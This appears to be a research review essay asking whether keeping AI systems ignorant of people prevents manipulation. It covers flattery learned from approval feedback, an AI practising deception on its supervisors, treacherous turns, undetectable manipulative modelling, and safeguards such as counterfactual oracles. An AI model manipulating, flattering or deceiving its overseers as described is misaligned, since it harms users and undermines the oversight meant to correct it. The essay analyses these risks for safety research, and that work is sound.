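| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

The system in the first row knows a good deal about people, and the one in the second row knows very little. Comparing them shows that ignorance is a strong safeguard when failures are easy to notice, such as a clumsy attempt to get an engineer's password. The third system is just as ignorant as the second, but hardly anyone notices its failures. Flattery that doesn't work looks like an ordinary friendly reply, so a chatbot could fail thousands of times without alarming anyone. The calculation leaves out what the system learns from its failures, which would improve its chances, and its targets' growing suspicion, which would reduce them.

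Some manipulation allows only one attempt. A fraudster may get a single chance to persuade a particular finance director to approve a transfer, but he can practise on other finance directors first. An AI that needed to deceive the few people who supervise it would have almost nobody to practise on, so withholding human models from it would protect those people better than it would protect the public.

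A system rewarded for people's responses will not necessarily learn to exploit them, because honest help also earns approval and training may not find anything that earns more. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model explored only by random sampling. But when they tried to optimise conversations of up to ten steps, training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with optimising over one or two steps. Better training methods might remove that obstacle.

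The reward also has to measure the right thing. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI and then report their opinions. That is plenty of data, but what people say straight afterwards may not match what they believe or how they will act next month. A system trained on those reports might become very good at winning agreement that fades soon after the conversation.

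Finally, a system can receive people's reactions without being rewarded for them. A satellite navigation program detects that the driver has missed a turn and plots a new route, but it isn't rewarded when the driver follows its directions. This is consistent with the argument, which concludes only that withholding human models fails to prevent manipulation while the reward remains. However, removing the reward isn't enough to prevent manipulation if a system already knows a lot about people. In MindGames, o3 answered its targets' objections because the researchers had given it the goal of persuading them, not because their reactions were training it.

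The argument therefore refutes the view that withholding human models would prevent manipulation, but not Kumar and Garrabrant's weaker claim that systems without such models would be safer. The table supports their claim wherever failures are easy to notice.

### Garrabrant and Shah on what overseers can see

Garrabrant had revised his reasons by February 2021, when he discussed the question with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a transcript of their discussion. Garrabrant now worried less that a system that models people would suddenly begin to manipulate them, and more that overseers couldn't tell if it did. He thought that twenty years of serious work might enable overseers to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people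 for a legitimate purpose from one that models them to manipulate them. A ban on all thoughts about people is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on only the manipulative ones.

Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but was more optimistic about oversight. He also argued that the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task and much less on the source of the feedback. People could train a system to do physics without teaching it much about themselves, but a system for sales or marketing has to understand customers no matter how developers train it.

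Garrabrant replied that the feedback matters more when overseers judge how a system works as well as its results. Someone who marks the solution to an equation right or wrong reveals little about himself, but if he comments on every step, he reveals which kinds of reasoning he finds convincing. Shah accepted this and guessed, with numbers he said he had made up, that feedback on the process might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold but would add only about 1% in a marketing system.

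It is hard to keep a system ignorant of people while supervising it closely. Supervision could catch dangerous reasoning, but it also gives the system information about its supervisors. Shah preferred to accept that risk because he expected the oversight to be good enough to prevent manipulation. Garrabrant was satisfied with neither approach, so he wanted researchers to investigate both.

They also disagreed about whether a system would stay ignorant of people. Shah thought a somewhat superhuman physics system would probably be safe, because it couldn't carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can defy its operators. A much more capable system might seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the people who control those resources, and it could learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant answered that he didn't want to use such systems forever. He hoped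 the systems could develop a technology, such as brain scanning, that would make a safer approach possible.

Shah ended the conversation slightly more interested in the idea but still unwilling to put resources into it. He thought it was unlikely to work and that people would struggle to do much with an AI that couldn't deal with them, but he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from marketing. Later research gives some support to Garrabrant's pessimism about oversight. Researchers who probe language models still disagree about whether they have found a model of the user or only the words that certain users tend to use, and detecting how a system intends to use such a model should be even harder.

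### Limiting feedback in three kinds of system

Shah's point about tasks is easiest to see in a theorem prover whose output goes to a proof checker. The checker accepts or rejects each proof regardless of human opinion, so forbidding human feedback would barely reduce the prover's accuracy. A little information about people could still leak in through the choice of problems, which reflects the interests of whoever set them. The leak would be more serious if developers began to reward proofs that mathematicians found elegant. They could collect such ratings only occasionally, or use them to choose among finished proofs without training the prover on them. Either would reduce the pressure to please people, but more of the correct proofs would be unreadable.

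The transit designer needs people's opinions, because nobody can write down everything a city wants from its railway. Reviewers could limit their feedback to "accept" or "reject". This would reveal less about how to impress them, but the engineers wouldn't learn that the plan had no lifts for wheelchair users. Fewer rounds of review would give hidden flaws fewer chances to survive by selection, but would leave more ordinary mistakes uncorrected.

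Restricting how the engineers use the feedback seems better. They could turn the comment about lifts into an explicit requirement and score designs on simulated journey times instead of reviewers' approval. A second panel, whose opinions never influenced the design, could examine only the final version. Kumar and Garrabrant compare human modelling to studying past exam papers, which raises a student's score without necessarily improving her knowledge of the subject. The second panel's review would be like an exam with no past papers, but it would work only once, because if the engineers revise the design after the panel objects, the panel's opinions will have influenced it.

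Limits are most necessary, and have the greatest drawbacks, for a chatbot rewarded for approval. It already knows a lot about people, and its training directly rewards using that knowledge to win approval. Reducing the number of ratings makes subtle patterns harder to learn, but a few dozen can be enough to learn a large effect such as the appeal of flattery. When Williams and colleagues diluted the feedback with standard safety datasets, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour didn't fall much, even when those datasets made up 75% of the training data. Its scores on safety tests did improve, which could have convinced a company that the problem was solved.

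The timing of feedback may matter more than its quantity. If a travel chatbot's users rated it after their trip, it would gain nothing by claiming to have booked a flight that didn't exist. But fewer people would respond, and the company would have to wait weeks for each result. Delayed ratings would also miss advice whose harm takes years to appear.

Companies can also train on feedback from paid annotators instead of users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators share. This change would prevent much of the targeting in their experiments, but not general flattery. Annotators also can't tell whether advice solved a stranger's problem. *Risks from AI persuasion* recommends against any fine-tuning on naive customer feedback. A company that followed this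 advice would lose free information about which answers people found useful, and would probably lose some customers to competitors that kept using such feedback.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Even a reward for accuracy can teach a system to influence people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulate companies whose profits depend partly on an AI's published forecasts, because investors and customers react to them. A company that would otherwise make a profit of 6 instead makes

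0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × forecast.

If the AI predicts a profit of 6, the company makes 7.8. A simple program that replaces each forecast with the last observed profit would next predict 7.8, then 8.88, and eventually settle at 10.5, where the forecast comes true. The program would have raised the company's profit by 75% without any information about investors except the profit itself. This accident would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires intent, but it shows that a program with a channel to people and a measure of success can influence them without a human model.

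Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions and earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, people read the answer and the AI gets nothing. Occasionally, at random, a computer hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. The reward is

R = −I × (F − o)²,

where o is the prediction, F is the true outcome, and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer can't affect the outcome, so the AI does best by giving its honest expectation. In the summary of *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability.

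Such an oracle learns slowly, because if the computer hides one answer in a hundred, the AI needs a hundred questions for each training example. It also predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is slightly different from what people asked, so in the simulation its published forecasts remained wrong however long it trained. It can handle only questions whose outcomes a computer can measure. To ask whether a treatment works, doctors would have to give patients the treatment even when the prediction was hidden from them. The method can't train a chatbot on approval, because people can't approve of a reply they haven't read.

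Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider restricting an AI to a short list of safe answers. With 5 bits, it can choose among 32 answers, which leaves little room for a persuasive speech. Two such systems could together answer a question with 1,024 possible answers, but their outputs, each harmless on its own, might combine into a dangerous message. The restriction also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, since a single number is enough for those.

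The most developed recent proposal lets an AI learn as much about people as it can. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It learns from a fixed dataset that presents most texts as records that somebody made a claim. The system therefore learns to explain human goals and lies without being trained to adopt them. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people read its predictions.

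Bengio and colleagues also rule out choosing between predictors based on the results of deploying them. In principle, this blocks the feedback loop that Kumar and Garrabrant left open. A company might find the rule hard to follow, since it would have to ignore which version its customers preferred. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but only under assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are. They also specify what converting ordinary texts into records must achieve, but don't provide a finished method for doing it.

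Bengio and colleagues' safety argument explicitly excludes people who misuse an honest predictor. A fraudster could ask it how a lonely widower would respond to each of twelve messages, then send the most promising one. The reward model in Hackenburg's political experiments did much the same job, and it needed no goals of its own to make another AI more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor also estimate the harm an answer might cause and withhold the answer if the risk was too high. To stop the fraudster, the predictor would need a good enough model of people to recognise from his questions that he planned to deceive someone.
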